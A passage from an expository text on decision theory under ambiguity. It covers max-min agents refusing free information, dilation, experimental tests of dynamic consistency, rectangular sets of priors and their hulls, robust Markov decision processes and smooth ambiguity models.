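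A naive agent doesn't try to avoid the report, and a trader can exploit it. Suppose the agent plans to bet on red and utility equals money. Before the report, it will pay 0.3 to switch to black, because 2/3 − 0.3 is more than 1/3. If the report is "not yellow", it will pay another 0.3 to switch back to red, which raises its worst-case value by 1/3. It now holds its original bet and has paid 0.6. If the ball is yellow, it has paid 0.3 for a switch that made no difference, so it loses money whatever the ball's colour. A sophisticated agent that knows both offers are coming refuses the first. It avoids the loss but gives up the plan it values at 2/3.

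Except for the trader's profit, these losses are reductions in what the agent can guarantee itself. An agent that switches to red still wins more often than one that keeps to black if fewer than 30 of the balls are black. Good's theorem has a similar limit, since free evidence can mislead a Bayesian on a particular occasion. The theorem concerns what the Bayesian expects beforehand, by its own prior, and the max-min agent does badly by the corresponding standard, which is what it can guarantee beforehand.

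### Dilation

Only one of the two reports causes trouble in the urn example, whereas every possible message does with dilation. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which the signal's connection to the quantity being predicted is unknown. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman named the effect in 1993, and two coins are enough to produce it.

Someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a second coin that lands heads with probability β, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Every prior gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. The agent then learns only whether the two coins landed the same way up. For each β,

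P(same) = ½β + ½(1 − β) = ½,

P(fair coin heads | same) = ½β / ½ = β,

P(fair coin heads | different) = ½(1 − β) / ½ = 1 − β.

Whether the agent learns that the coins match or that they differ, its probability that the fair coin landed heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent knows in advance that this will happen.

Suppose the agent can pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the message arrives, a plan to buy the ticket whatever the message is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under every prior. After either message, the ticket's worst-case value is 0, so the agent refuses to buy. A sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the message. An agent that already owned the ticket would sell it for 0.01 after either message, although it valued the ticket at 0.5 before the message. If the agent could neither buy nor sell, hearing the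 message would not affect its payoff.

The mechanism is the same as in the urn. Under a plan to buy the ticket whichever message arrives, the ticket wins with probability β half the time and 1 − β half the time, which averages to 1/2 for every β. Once a message arrives, only one of those probabilities applies, so the chance of winning depends on the unknown β.

Whether a message widens or narrows the agent's probabilities depends on which priors the set contains. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2023, show this with an urn whose contents are themselves unknown. Let the probability of a red ball lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and let a message name the right colour with a probability that also lies between 1/4 and 3/4. If the set includes every combination of the two, the updated probability of red runs from 1/10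 to 9/10 after either message. Now suppose that the set contains only two priors and their mixtures, one with few red balls and a reliable message, the other with many red balls and an unreliable one. The message "red" then leaves red with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the ambiguity disappears. (The message "black" still widens the range to between 1/10 and 9/10.)

Some philosophers, including Roger White, see dilation as a reason to reject sets of priors. If the agent knows that it will have no definite opinion about the fair coin whichever message it receives, it is hard to see what the message could teach it. James Joyce, who defended sets of probabilities in 2010, replied that the message is evidence, but the agent can't tell how it bears on the coin. If β is 0.9, a match is strong evidence for heads, and if β is 0.1, it is strong evidence for tails. Only an agent whose best estimate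 of β is 1/2 can treat a match as irrelevant, so an agent with no estimate of β can't claim to know that a match leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

This is a good defence of the wide interval as a description of the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing the ticket. The refusal comes from the max-min rule, which evaluates the ticket as if β were 0 after a match and 1 after a mismatch. Under Bewley's rule, an agent with the same beliefs has no preference between buying and refusing after the message, and with inertia it carries out its plan to buy.

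### Is avoiding free information irrational?

In 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticised theories of ambiguity aversion, arguing that if the choices in Ellsberg's urn are rational, then so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information. They also objected that an agent that keeps to its plan lets its choice between red and black depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even when it knows the ball is not yellow. They likened this to letting sunk costs influence a decision. They preferred to explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied rule of thumb. People learn to be wary of bets on unknown odds because, outside the laboratory, the person offering the bet may have rigged it, and they remain wary even when nobody has.

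Siniscalchi's reply separated two effects of receiving information. Information has a value of its own, which is never negative even under ambiguity, but receiving it before the choice also takes away the agent's chance to commit. We can measure both effects with the urn. For an agent that does not randomise, the table gives the value of its position beforehand when the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

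| Decision | No report | Report, and the agent carries out its best plan | Report, and the agent chooses afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 1 regardless; bet on red or black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Name the colour of the ball | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When the agent has to name the colour, the report raises the value of its best plan from 1/3 to 2/3, but losing the ability to commit lowers the value back to 1/3. When yellow pays 1 regardless, the report is of no use, so only the loss from being unable to commit remains. The middle column can never be lower than the first, because an agent that will receive a report can plan to ignore it. This holds for any fixed ranking of plans, whether or not the agent has a single prior.

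Siniscalchi's analysis shows that the agent isn't confused about the value of evidence. It avoids the report for the same reason that the man who will want to stay at the party arranges a lift home. But the reply is incomplete, because the man's tastes change during the evening, while the agent only receives a report it expected and understood, with no change in its tastes. Someone who already accepts that it is reasonable to prefer black before the report and red after it will also find it reasonable to refuse the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard that reversal as the problem, so an explanation that assumes the reversal is reasonable cannot persuade them. In their rejoinder, they credited ambiguity theorists with exposing a real weakness of Bayesian method, which is that it doesn't explain which beliefs are reasonable in the first place.

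In 2016, the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele accepted that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with sets of probabilities, and they preferred decision rules that permit an agent to turn down free evidence over rules that require the agent to do so. Bewley's rule is permissive in this sense. It leaves the two plans in the urn example unranked, so the agent may accept or decline the report and has no reason to pay to avoid it. A sophisticated max-min agent strictly prefers not to hear the report and would pay to avoid it. If Bradley and Steele are right, their argument defends sets of priors but counts against combining them with the max-min rule and prior-by-prior updating.

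### Do people change their plans?

Economists have tested whether people who dislike ambiguity behave in these ways. Bleichrodt and colleagues ran an experiment with 157 subjects at Erasmus University Rotterdam in March 2018. They first sorted the subjects using a version of Ellsberg's urn, a bag of 100 cards of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Another participant had chosen the proportions without knowing how they might affect the payoffs. Subjects bet on one colour and then on a pair of colours, for a prize of €10. Since they could pick either blue or yellow, and these colours averaged 33.5 cards each, choosing red lowered their expected winnings by about 5 cents.

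The test of planning used a second bag with 200 numbered cards. The odd-numbered and even-numbered halves each had 33 red cards, M blue cards and 67 − M yellow cards, where M was unknown. Subjects chose a colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards wins on 67 of the 200 cards, whatever M is, while betting on red in both cases wins on 66. The participant who had filled the bag and drawn the card then announced whether its number was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again.

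Before the announcement, a max-min agent chooses one of the two hedges, each of which wins with a known probability of 33.5%. The announcement causes dilation. If the card is odd, the bet on blue wins with a probability from 1% to 67%, and if it is even, the bet on yellow wins with a probability from 0% to 66%. Red still wins with a probability of 33%, so the agent switches to red after either announcement.

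Of the 157 subjects, 66 were neutral towards ambiguity, 51 were averse to it, 12 sought it and 28 gave mixed answers. Among the averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency by changing their colour after the announcement, and 26% violated consequentialism, which Bleichrodt and colleagues measured by comparing the choice after the announcement with the choice from the first bag. Among the neutral subjects, 21% violated each principle. They had no reason to violate either, so their 21% is a rough estimate of how often people do so through carelessness or indifference. If so, ambiguity aversion accounts for a sizeable increase in changed plans but hardly any of the violations of consequentialism.

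The comparison is sharpest among subjects who had hedged. Of the 22 averse subjects who chose a hedge, 17 (77%) switched to red after the announcement and four kept to their plan. Of the neutral subjects who chose a hedge, 10% switched to red. The numbers are small, but most of the averse subjects switched in the direction that prior-by-prior updating predicts.

Across all the subjects, 66% were dynamically consistent and 73% satisfied consequentialism, but the first figure overstates how well people kept to a hedging plan. It includes 43 people who planned to bet on red in both cases, although either hedge would have won on one more card. They could easily keep to their plan because they had no hedge to abandon. If they are not counted as consistent, the share falls to 39% of all subjects and 18% of the ambiguity-averse subjects. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these people disliked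 ambiguity and avoided it in the most obvious way, without working out that the ambiguity of the two other colours could cancel out.

An earlier experiment by Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort, published in 2012, found much the same result using a different method. Subjects only imagined receiving information about the draw. The experimenters separated ambiguity-averse from ambiguity-neutral subjects by asking how strong their preferences were, and no money depended on their answers. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, 73% of the subjects satisfied consequentialism and 32% were dynamically consistent. Among the ambiguity-averse subjects, 14.5% were dynamically consistent.

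Neither result shows whether people foresee their own reversals. When the subjects in Rotterdam made their plan, they did not know that they would hear an announcement and choose again. Without that warning, a sophisticated agent would behave just like a naive one. Only a resolute agent would behave differently, by keeping its hedge, as four of the 22 averse subjects who hedged did. The measure of consequentialism also assumes that subjects thought about the two bags in the same way, even though different people had filled them.

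### Do people avoid information?

Shishkin and Ortoleva tested dilation more directly, with 91 undergraduates at Princeton in February 2019. Subjects stated how much money they would accept in place of a bet that paid $20 if a ball drawn from an urn was the colour they named. The urn held 50 balls of each colour. Subjects then valued a similar bet after receiving a message about the ball's colour. Whether the message was true depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, which held chips of two colours in unknown proportions.

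The message makes a bet with known odds ambiguous. If it names red, the probability that the ball is red equals the probability that the message is true, which the subject doesn't know. If she thinks this probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, then under the max-min rule, with utility proportional to money, the value of the bet falls from $10 to $4, whichever colour the message names and whichever colour she bets on. A subject who treats the bag of chips like an urn of unknown composition should value the bet after the message exactly as much as a bet on such an urn. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, the median ambiguity-averse subject valued a bet on the ambiguous urn at $2.50 less than a bet on the known one, so the message should have lowered the value of the bet by a similar amount.

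The table leaves out two subjects who repeatedly gave answers that made no sense, such as preferring a bet that could win $20 to a certain $20.

| Response to the message | Averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Did not change the value | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued the bet more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave up a higher prize to avoid the message | 37% | 43% | 18% |
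| Accepted a lower prize to receive it | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Most of the averse subjects didn't change their valuation after the message. 31% lowered it, compared with 3% of the neutral subjects. This difference may partly support the theory, but it could also come from errors in the subjects' answers. A subject who stated too high a value for the first bet would look averse to ambiguity and would also seem to mark the bet down after the message, because both measures use that answer. When Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two outliers, they found no relation among the averse subjects between the strength of their aversion and the size of their reaction.

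The figures on avoidance are even less favourable, because ambiguity-neutral subjects gave up money to avoid the message at least as often as ambiguity-averse subjects did. A Bayesian has no reason to do this, so something other than ambiguity must have contributed. Some subjects may have preferred an easier question.

The people who sought ambiguity did react, and most of them valued the bet more highly after the message. Shishkin and Ortoleva conclude that people don't generally ignore such messages, and they suggest that averse subjects may choose not to process a message that could only hurt them, which would amount to carrying out the original plan. They also consider whether subjects follow a rule that takes the other branches into account, as Hanany and Klibanoff propose. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that many subjects saw an urn with 50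 balls of each colour and thought no further. The simpler explanation fits the averse and neutral subjects well, but it doesn't fully account for the others. In a study from the same year, which Shishkin and Ortoleva describe, Yucheng Liang found that people generally react too little to information of uncertain quality, especially good news.

True and perfectly clear information can harm a max-min agent, as can a message of doubtful reliability. In the urn and in the Rotterdam experiment, the harm comes from losing a hedge. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, found that people can place a negative value on such information when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible, and that the value they place on it is correlated with their aversion to ambiguity. They also report that neither a dislike of complexity nor information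 of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the results. In the 2020 version of the study, *A Test of Information Aversion*, they had already stressed that the information was truthful and unambiguous.

The two findings are compatible. A subject who hears a dubious message about a 50–50 urn can ignore it and still treat the bet as 50–50. Ignoring the announcement that the card is odd does not restore the hedge, because the remaining bet on blue depends on the number of blue cards among the odd ones. The subject instead has to remember why she chose blue and decide that the reason still applies. People plausibly manage the first task much more often than the second, although no experiment described here compares the two on the same subjects.

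### What people's choices can show about rationality

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that models of ambiguity aversion should give up dynamic consistency rather than consequentialism, but only if the models aim to describe behaviour. Of the averse subjects who hedged, 77% then abandoned their hedge. The restriction to descriptive models matters because this result may mean either that most people find it reasonable to judge the bet afresh or that most people make the same mistake.

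Ellsberg had in mind the more demanding test of whether people stood by their choices after seeing the conflict with Savage's axioms. Nobody in Rotterdam told subjects that they had swapped a guaranteed 67 winning cards for 66, or asked whether they wanted to revise the plan, the switch or neither. The mistake, if it was one, cost 5 cents. An experiment that showed people both choices and let them change either would give better evidence of what they endorse, though they could still be wrong after reflection.

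The experiments do bear on each side's explanations. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace Ellsberg's choices to a suspicion that somebody has rigged the odds. In the Rotterdam experiment, the person who filled the bag did not know how its contents would affect anyone's payoffs, and the subjects chose their own winning colours, yet about a third of them still paid to avoid ambiguity. This is stronger evidence against a reasoned suspicion of the organisers than against a habit of suspicion, since a misapplied habit would persist even where it serves no purpose.

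The results also give only limited support to the max-min rule, because any theory in which people dislike unknown odds and then judge the remaining bet on its own predicts the switch to red. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that direct tests have found little support for max-min as a description of behaviour. Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler reported in 2011 that people rated a coin flip between two complementary ambiguous bets below either bet alone. A max-min agent would never do this, because the coin flip removes the ambiguity.

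How often people reverse their plans matters to anyone who wants to help them carry those plans out, whether or not the reversals are rational. Someone who would drop a hedge once half of it becomes irrelevant can gain from a binding commitment made beforehand, or from placing both bets before the news arrives, while someone who would keep the hedge anyway gains nothing from either.

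## Can the set of priors be shaped so that planning and updating agree?

A max-min agent that updates prior by prior will carry out its own plan if its set of priors has the right shape. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified that shape in 2003, for an agent that knows in advance which observations it might make and in what order. Their condition also lets the agent find its best plan by working backwards. But in the urn example, an agent that remains uncertain about the odds can meet the condition only by giving up its knowledge that a third of the balls are red.

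### Rectangular sets

Suppose the agent will learn which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred. A distribution over states then has two parts, the probabilities of the events and the conditional probabilities of the states within each event. Take the event probabilities from one prior P₀, the conditional probabilities within E₁ from a prior P₁, those within E₂ from a prior P₂, and so on. The result is a new distribution,

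R(s) = P₀(Eᵢ) · Pᵢ(s | Eᵢ) for every state s in Eᵢ.

Economists call this operation *pasting*. A set of priors is *rectangular* for these events if it contains every distribution that pasting can produce from its members.

Savochkin and colleagues give a clear statement of Epstein and Schneider's theorem for two events. Suppose an agent follows the max-min rule before and after it learns which event occurred, with the same utilities throughout. It is dynamically consistent and consequentialist for those events exactly when its original set is rectangular and its later sets come from prior-by-prior updating. (The general result assumes that every prior gives each event a positive probability. In the urn, yellow has probability zero if b = 2/3, but this does no harm because a report of "yellow" leaves nothing uncertain.)

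One half of the theorem has a short proof. Working backwards undervalued the plan to bet on black in the urn because no single prior combined the worst case for each event with the worst event probabilities. If the set is rectangular, the pasted distribution R combines them and belongs to the set, so working backwards gives the same value as evaluating the whole plan:

V(π) = min over P in C of Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · Vᵢ(π), where Vᵢ(π) = min over Q in C of E_Q[u | Eᵢ].

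Replacing the action after Eᵢ with a better one raises Vᵢ and cannot lower V, so the best actions after each event together form a best plan. In Grünwald and Halpern's terms, the bookie gains nothing by waiting for the observation, because every choice available after it is also available before it.

The same reasoning works over many periods. Let Vₜ be the agent's value at time t, uₜ its utility from what it consumes then, and δ the factor by which it discounts the future. Then

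Vₜ = uₜ + δ · min over p in Pₜ of E_p[Vₜ₊₁],

where Pₜ is the set of probabilities the agent considers for its next observation. A modeller can start from these one-step sets, which Epstein and Schneider later used to model learning, and pasting them together gives a rectangular set over whole histories.

### The urn's rectangular hull

The smallest rectangular set that contains a given set is its *rectangular hull*. For a report of whether the ball is yellow, the urn's original priors tie two numbers together. As b rises, the probability of "not yellow" goes from 1/3 to 1 and the conditional probability of black from 0 to 2/3. In the hull they vary independently. Writing m for the probability of "not yellow" and q for the conditional probability of black,

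P(red) = m(1 − q), P(black) = mq, P(yellow) = 1 − m.

| Bet | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, hull | Where the hull's minimum lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 | m = 1/3, q = 2/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | q = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | m = 1, q = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | m = 1, q = 0 |

The agent still prefers red to black, but it now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which reverses the second of Ellsberg's preferences. Whether yellow pays 0 or 1, it plans to bet on red after the report "not yellow", and it still wants to once it hears the report.

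The hull contains distributions that no urn of the kind described could produce, such as 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls, or 90 red balls. An agent with the original set uses the same impossible combination of 90 red balls when it works backwards, which makes a bet on "black or yellow" worthless. An agent with the hull knows that 30 balls are red, but it evaluates its bets as if the number could be anything from 10 to 90.

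Choosing a different set does not avoid this. Suppose that red has probability 1/3 throughout a rectangular set, so that m(1 − q) = 1/3 for every member. If two members had different values of m, the set would also contain a prior combining one's m with the other's q, and that prior would give red a probability other than 1/3. Every member must therefore have the same m and the same q, so the set contains only one prior.

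Starting with less ambiguity does not preserve the second preference either. If b runs only from 1/4 to 5/12, red is worth 7/27 under the hull and black is worth 1/4, so the agent keeps the first preference. But "red or yellow" is worth 7/12 and "black or yellow" 4/7, so the second preference still narrowly reverses. Any rectangular set makes the agent both consistent and consequentialist for this report, so the payoff on yellow cannot affect its choice between red and black.

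The hull correctly describes a different urn. Suppose one person chooses how many of the 90 balls are yellow, up to 60. Someone else, without knowing that choice, decides what fraction of the remaining balls are black, up to two thirds, and makes the rest red. The number of yellow balls then places no constraint on the proportion of black balls among the others. Rectangularity makes planning easier, but it is also a claim about the world, and that claim is false for Ellsberg's urn.

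### One order of information at a time

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent is told. If the agent instead learns whether the ball is *red*, the original set does not need to be enlarged. Every prior gives red a probability of 1/3, and the probability of black given that the ball is not red ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. Combining any of these conditional probabilities with a probability of 1/3 for red gives a distribution already in the set.

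The hull for the yellow report, however, is not rectangular for the red report. It contains one distribution that gives red a probability of 1/9 and another that makes black certain if the ball is not red. Pasting the first distribution's probability of red together with the second's conditional probabilities gives black a probability of 8/9, but no distribution in the hull gives black more than 2/3. To be consistent for both reports, the agent would have to enlarge its set further.

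Statisticians face a similar problem with the order of events. They usually describe data by a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of an unknown parameter. If a statistician combines a set of priors over the parameter with one likelihood, the resulting set is rectangular for someone who learns the parameter first and the data second. In practice, statisticians see the data first. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) uses a 2018 result by Andrew Ellis to show that, if every observation is possible at every parameter value, the set can be rectangular for both orders only if it started from a single prior. Lim adds that calling such sets rectangular without specifying an order can mislead readers.

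Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this dependence on the order of information. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) reports their argument that a sensible theory of updating should also cover what happens when the information changes slightly, not just the cases where the theory works. A defender can reply that many problems have a fixed timetable. For example, a firm that publishes its accounts every quarter gives investors the same kind of information in the same order each time. This reply is weaker when the agent can choose what to find out.

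In the urn case, for example, the agent may be able to decline the report. If it hears nothing, the original set causes no conflict and the bet on black is worth 2/3. If it hears the report and uses the hull, its best plan is worth 1/3. An agent that compares these two values would pay up to 1/3 to avoid the report, as would a sophisticated agent with the original set. Using the hull in both cases removes this incentive to pay, but then the agent bets on red even when no report is coming.

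### The case for enlarging the set

Some economists nevertheless recommend the hull. In *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022) consider a policymaker with a panel of experts, each with a single prior. The policymaker follows Bewley's rule where the experts agree and the max-min rule where they disagree. This can lead to reversals after new information, so Bastianello and colleagues ask which imaginary experts the policymaker should add to the panel.

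The policymaker keeps all the original experts and adds every new expert who meets two conditions. Before the news, the new expert must agree with some original expert about the probability of each event that the news could report. After the news, the new expert's updated opinion must match that of some original expert, who can be a different one for each event. Bastianello and colleagues prove that the enlarged panel is the rectangular hull.

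The expert who believes there are 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls illustrates the conditions. Beforehand, this expert gives yellow the same probability as the original expert for whom b = 0. After learning that the ball is not yellow, this expert agrees with the one for whom b = 2/3. Adding only this expert would not be enough, because the bet on black with a prize on yellow would still be worth 2/3 beforehand and the agent would still switch to red. The policymaker also needs the expert who believes that all 90 balls are red.

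Bastianello and colleagues apply the idea to a government that must decide whether to lock down a country when a new virus appears. The virus may be extremely deadly, a false alarm, or a known seasonal flu. All the experts give the deadly case a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. The government will be popular if it locks down and the virus is deadly, or if it stays open and the virus is not deadly. Every expert therefore gives the government a 2/3 chance of being popular if it stays open and a 1/3 chance if it locks down.

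Tests will soon show whether the virus is the flu. If they rule it out, the worst-case chance of success is 30/89 (about 0.34) for a lockdown and 1/31 (about 0.03) for staying open. To avoid a reversal, the government enlarges its panel. One new expert gives the deadly case a probability of 89/93 (about 96%). With the larger panel, the worst-case chance of success before testing falls to about 0.12 for a lockdown and 0.04 for staying open, so the government locks down immediately.

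Bastianello and colleagues present this as the more cautious policy, but the example also gives a reason to doubt their method. The original experts disagreed about many things, yet they all considered staying open twice as likely to succeed as locking down. The enlarged panel overturns this unanimous judgement because of opinions that none of the experts held. If the government could wait for the test results, the enlarged panel would favour locking down only once the flu was ruled out. That plan has a worst-case chance of success of 31/90, about 0.34, under both panels, so the original panel still rates it well below never locking down.

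Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the hull with an example where either of two reports changes the agent's mind in the same way. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A ball is drawn, and the agent will learn either that it is red or blue, or that it is yellow or pink. Before the report, a bet on "blue or yellow" has a chance of exactly 1/2. After either report, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, so an ambiguity-averse agent would rather have a sure payment of 1/2. Consistency then requires the agent to prefer the sure payment from the start.

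In Ceron and Vergopoulos's view, the original information leaves out the fact that the bet will become ambiguous. The hull accounts for this by letting the share of red balls vary independently of the share of yellow ones, which lowers the bet's worst-case value from 1/2 to 0. Their axioms require the agent to respect its original information when comparing options that the next observation will settle completely, but not when comparing options that will remain uncertain. A second group of axioms requires caution, so the agent adopts the whole hull rather than part of it.

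In *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017) model an agent that receives a set of possible distributions and chooses its own set of priors in response. They call it "overselection" when the agent uses priors from outside the set it was given. They regard this as a sign of sophistication because the agent foresees a conflict and adjusts its preferences just enough to prevent it. Their axioms keep the chosen priors inside the rectangular hull of the given set, so an agent whose information is already rectangular adds no priors.

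The man who arranges a lift home from the party still thinks leaving at ten is best, and he protects that plan from his later self. The agent that adopts the hull instead changes its original ranking to match the later one. This doesn't help if the agent wants consistency in order to avoid plans that its original standards condemn. In the urn example, the agent still ends up betting on red. The hull makes more sense for someone who already trusts the later judgement and wants a plan that agrees with it.

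### When the hull adds beliefs the agent never held

Lim asks when a statistician can safely choose afresh after prior-by-prior updating (the *conditional* criterion) rather than choose a whole plan beforehand (the *ex ante* criterion). Lim shows that the conditional criterion is equivalent to evaluating plans over the rectangular hull, which may contain beliefs about the parameter that the statistician had ruled out. The difference between the two criteria is therefore not just that the conditional one is more conservative, as many statisticians think.

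His test applies when all the priors give the data the same probabilities. Let Π₀ be the set of priors over the parameter, μ(y) the probability of observing y, and Π_y the updated set after y. Choose one distribution from each updated set, average them using the weights μ(y), and collect every average that can arise in this way. Lim calls the priors and likelihood *Aumann plausible* if this collection is the original set:

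Σ_y μ(y) Π_y = Π₀.

A single prior always passes, because a Bayesian's updated probabilities average out to the original ones. The set of priors in the two-coin example of dilation fails because, after either message, some updated distribution gives heads on the fair coin a probability of 0. Averaging one such distribution from each message also gives 0, but every original prior gave heads a probability of 1/2.

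In Lim's main example, a decision maker must approve or reject a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect θ in the target population may differ from the study effect by up to 1, so θ lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The decision maker also believes that the average effect in the target population is zero. So if θ averages t when the study effect is 2, it averages −t when the study effect is −2, where t is unknown but lies between 1 and 3. Approving the policy yields a loss of −θ, and rejecting it yields a loss of 0.

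A study then gives a favourable or an unfavourable result and is right with probability p, which is at least 1/2. Always approving has an expected loss of zero beforehand, for every t. After the study, the expected loss is

(2p − 1)t if the result is unfavourable, and −(2p − 1)t if it is favourable.

The worst case is t = 3 after an unfavourable result and t = 1 after a favourable one. Since the two results are equally likely, the average of the worst-case losses is

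½ · 3(2p − 1) − ½ · (2p − 1) = 2p − 1.

"Always approve" looks worse as the study becomes more accurate, even though that rule ignores the study. With a perfectly accurate study the loss is 1, the same loss the decision maker would have calculated beforehand without the belief that the average effect is zero. The conditional criterion drops that belief because it combines a large harm in the bad case with a small benefit in the good one.

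The example concerns the value the criterion assigns to a fixed action. If the decision maker must commit to always approving or always rejecting, the ex ante criterion ranks the two equally, while the conditional one ranks rejection higher whenever p is above 1/2. If the decision can depend on the study, the best plan under both criteria is to approve after a favourable result and reject after an unfavourable one. So an agent with distorted values can still choose the right plan, at least in this case.

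Lim proves that, when the possible parameter values form a closed and bounded set, Aumann plausibility holds for *partially identified* sets of priors and no others. The definition groups together parameter values that give the data exactly the same probabilities, since no amount of data can distinguish them. In the example, one group contains the effects from −3 to −1 and the other those from 1 to 3. A set of priors is partially identified if all its members agree on the probability of each group and the distribution within one group can be chosen without regard to the distribution within another.

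One direction of the theorem holds because data change the probabilities of the groups but not the possible distributions within them, and averaging over the data restores the original group probabilities. The decision maker's belief that the average effect is zero violates the condition, because an average harm of 3 in one group then requires an average benefit of 3 in the other. Without that belief, the set of priors meets the condition. The priors for Ellsberg's urn also meet it if the report is about red, since they all give red a probability of 1/3 and differ only in the split between black and yellow. The theorem doesn't cover a report about yellow, because the priors give yellow different probabilities.

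Lim concludes that statisticians should use the conditional criterion only with partially identified sets. Even then, a plan's value can differ between the conditional and ex ante criteria, because the worst distribution within a group may vary with the data. Lim accepts this difference as genuine caution because no data could reveal the distribution within a group. His condition preserves the agent's original ranking of actions that do not depend on the data, but the agent's original best plan may not remain best.

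Aumann plausibility also removes one of the drawbacks of updating. If a set of priors is Aumann plausible, the worst-case loss of a fixed action after seeing the data, averaged over the data, equals its worst-case loss beforehand. An agent that can choose its action after seeing the data does at least as well on average by this measure, so it has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the data. Lim proves the more general result that a more informative study is never worth less than a less informative one.

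Statisticians can use this condition when they build a set of priors. A common method starts with one best-guess prior and adds every distribution within a chosen distance of it. If the distance applies to the whole prior, the added distributions will generally assign different probabilities to the groups, and the set will fail the condition. The set will meet the condition if the statistician fixes the group probabilities and applies the distance separately within each group.

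### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers use rectangular sets to plan over long periods. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent moves between states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust* process, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to solve such problems by backward recursion if the worst probabilities for one state and action can be chosen independently of those for any other:

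V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + δ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state s′.

Independence can make the agent too cautious when one unknown fact affects several states. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms, slipping in the first with probability h and in the second with probability 0.2 − h, where h is between 0 and 0.2. The expected total is 0.2 slips, whatever h is. A rectangular model uses the worst-case probability of 0.2 in each room, so it predicts 0.4 slips. As in the urn example, the recursion loses the link between the probabilities, which here is that they sum to 0.2.

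### Other cautious criteria

The *smooth ambiguity* model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, replaces the minimum with an average. The agent gives each distribution P in its set a weight w(P) and values an act at

V(f) = Σ w(P) · φ(E_P[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another.

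This agent can reverse its plan too. Savochkin and colleagues consider one that gives equal weight to every composition of Ellsberg's urn, with bets that pay $100, utility equal to money and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). Beforehand, "black or yellow" scores 4.21 and "red or yellow" scores 4.17. If the agent then learns "not yellow" and updates each distribution but keeps its weight, red scores 3.98 and black 3.69. If it also adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, the gap narrows, but red still scores higher, at about 3.89 to black's 3.84.

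Savochkin and colleagues prove that, when each of two events contains at least two possible states, a smooth and strictly concave φ allows both consistency and consequentialism in only three cases. In the first, the agent has no ambiguity about which event will occur. In the second, it has no ambiguity about what is true within each event. In the third, φ has the exponential form φ(x) = −e^(−γx), up to scale, and the weights satisfy a further condition.

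That condition requires the agent to rank acts within an event the same way however probable the event is. This is demanding because a more probable event has a larger effect on expected utility, which makes the agent more averse to the ambiguity within it. In one example, the first event has a probability of 1/3 or 2/3. If it is 1/3, the conditional probability of the event's first state is 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. If it is 2/3, the conditional probability must have half its weight at 1/2 and a quarter at each of 1/3 and 2/3. The greater concentration around 1/2 exactly offsets the agent's greater aversion.

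A modeller can avoid these limits by applying the smooth rule one step at a time, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji did in 2009. The agent is then consistent by construction, but its ranking of whole plans usually no longer has the smooth form. Max-min avoids this problem because applying it one step at a time always gives the same ranking as applying it once to a rectangular set.

The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule that allows recursion more generally. The agent has one reference distribution Q but worries that it may be wrong, so it considers every other distribution and adds a penalty for its distance from Q:

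V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + θ · D(P‖Q) }.

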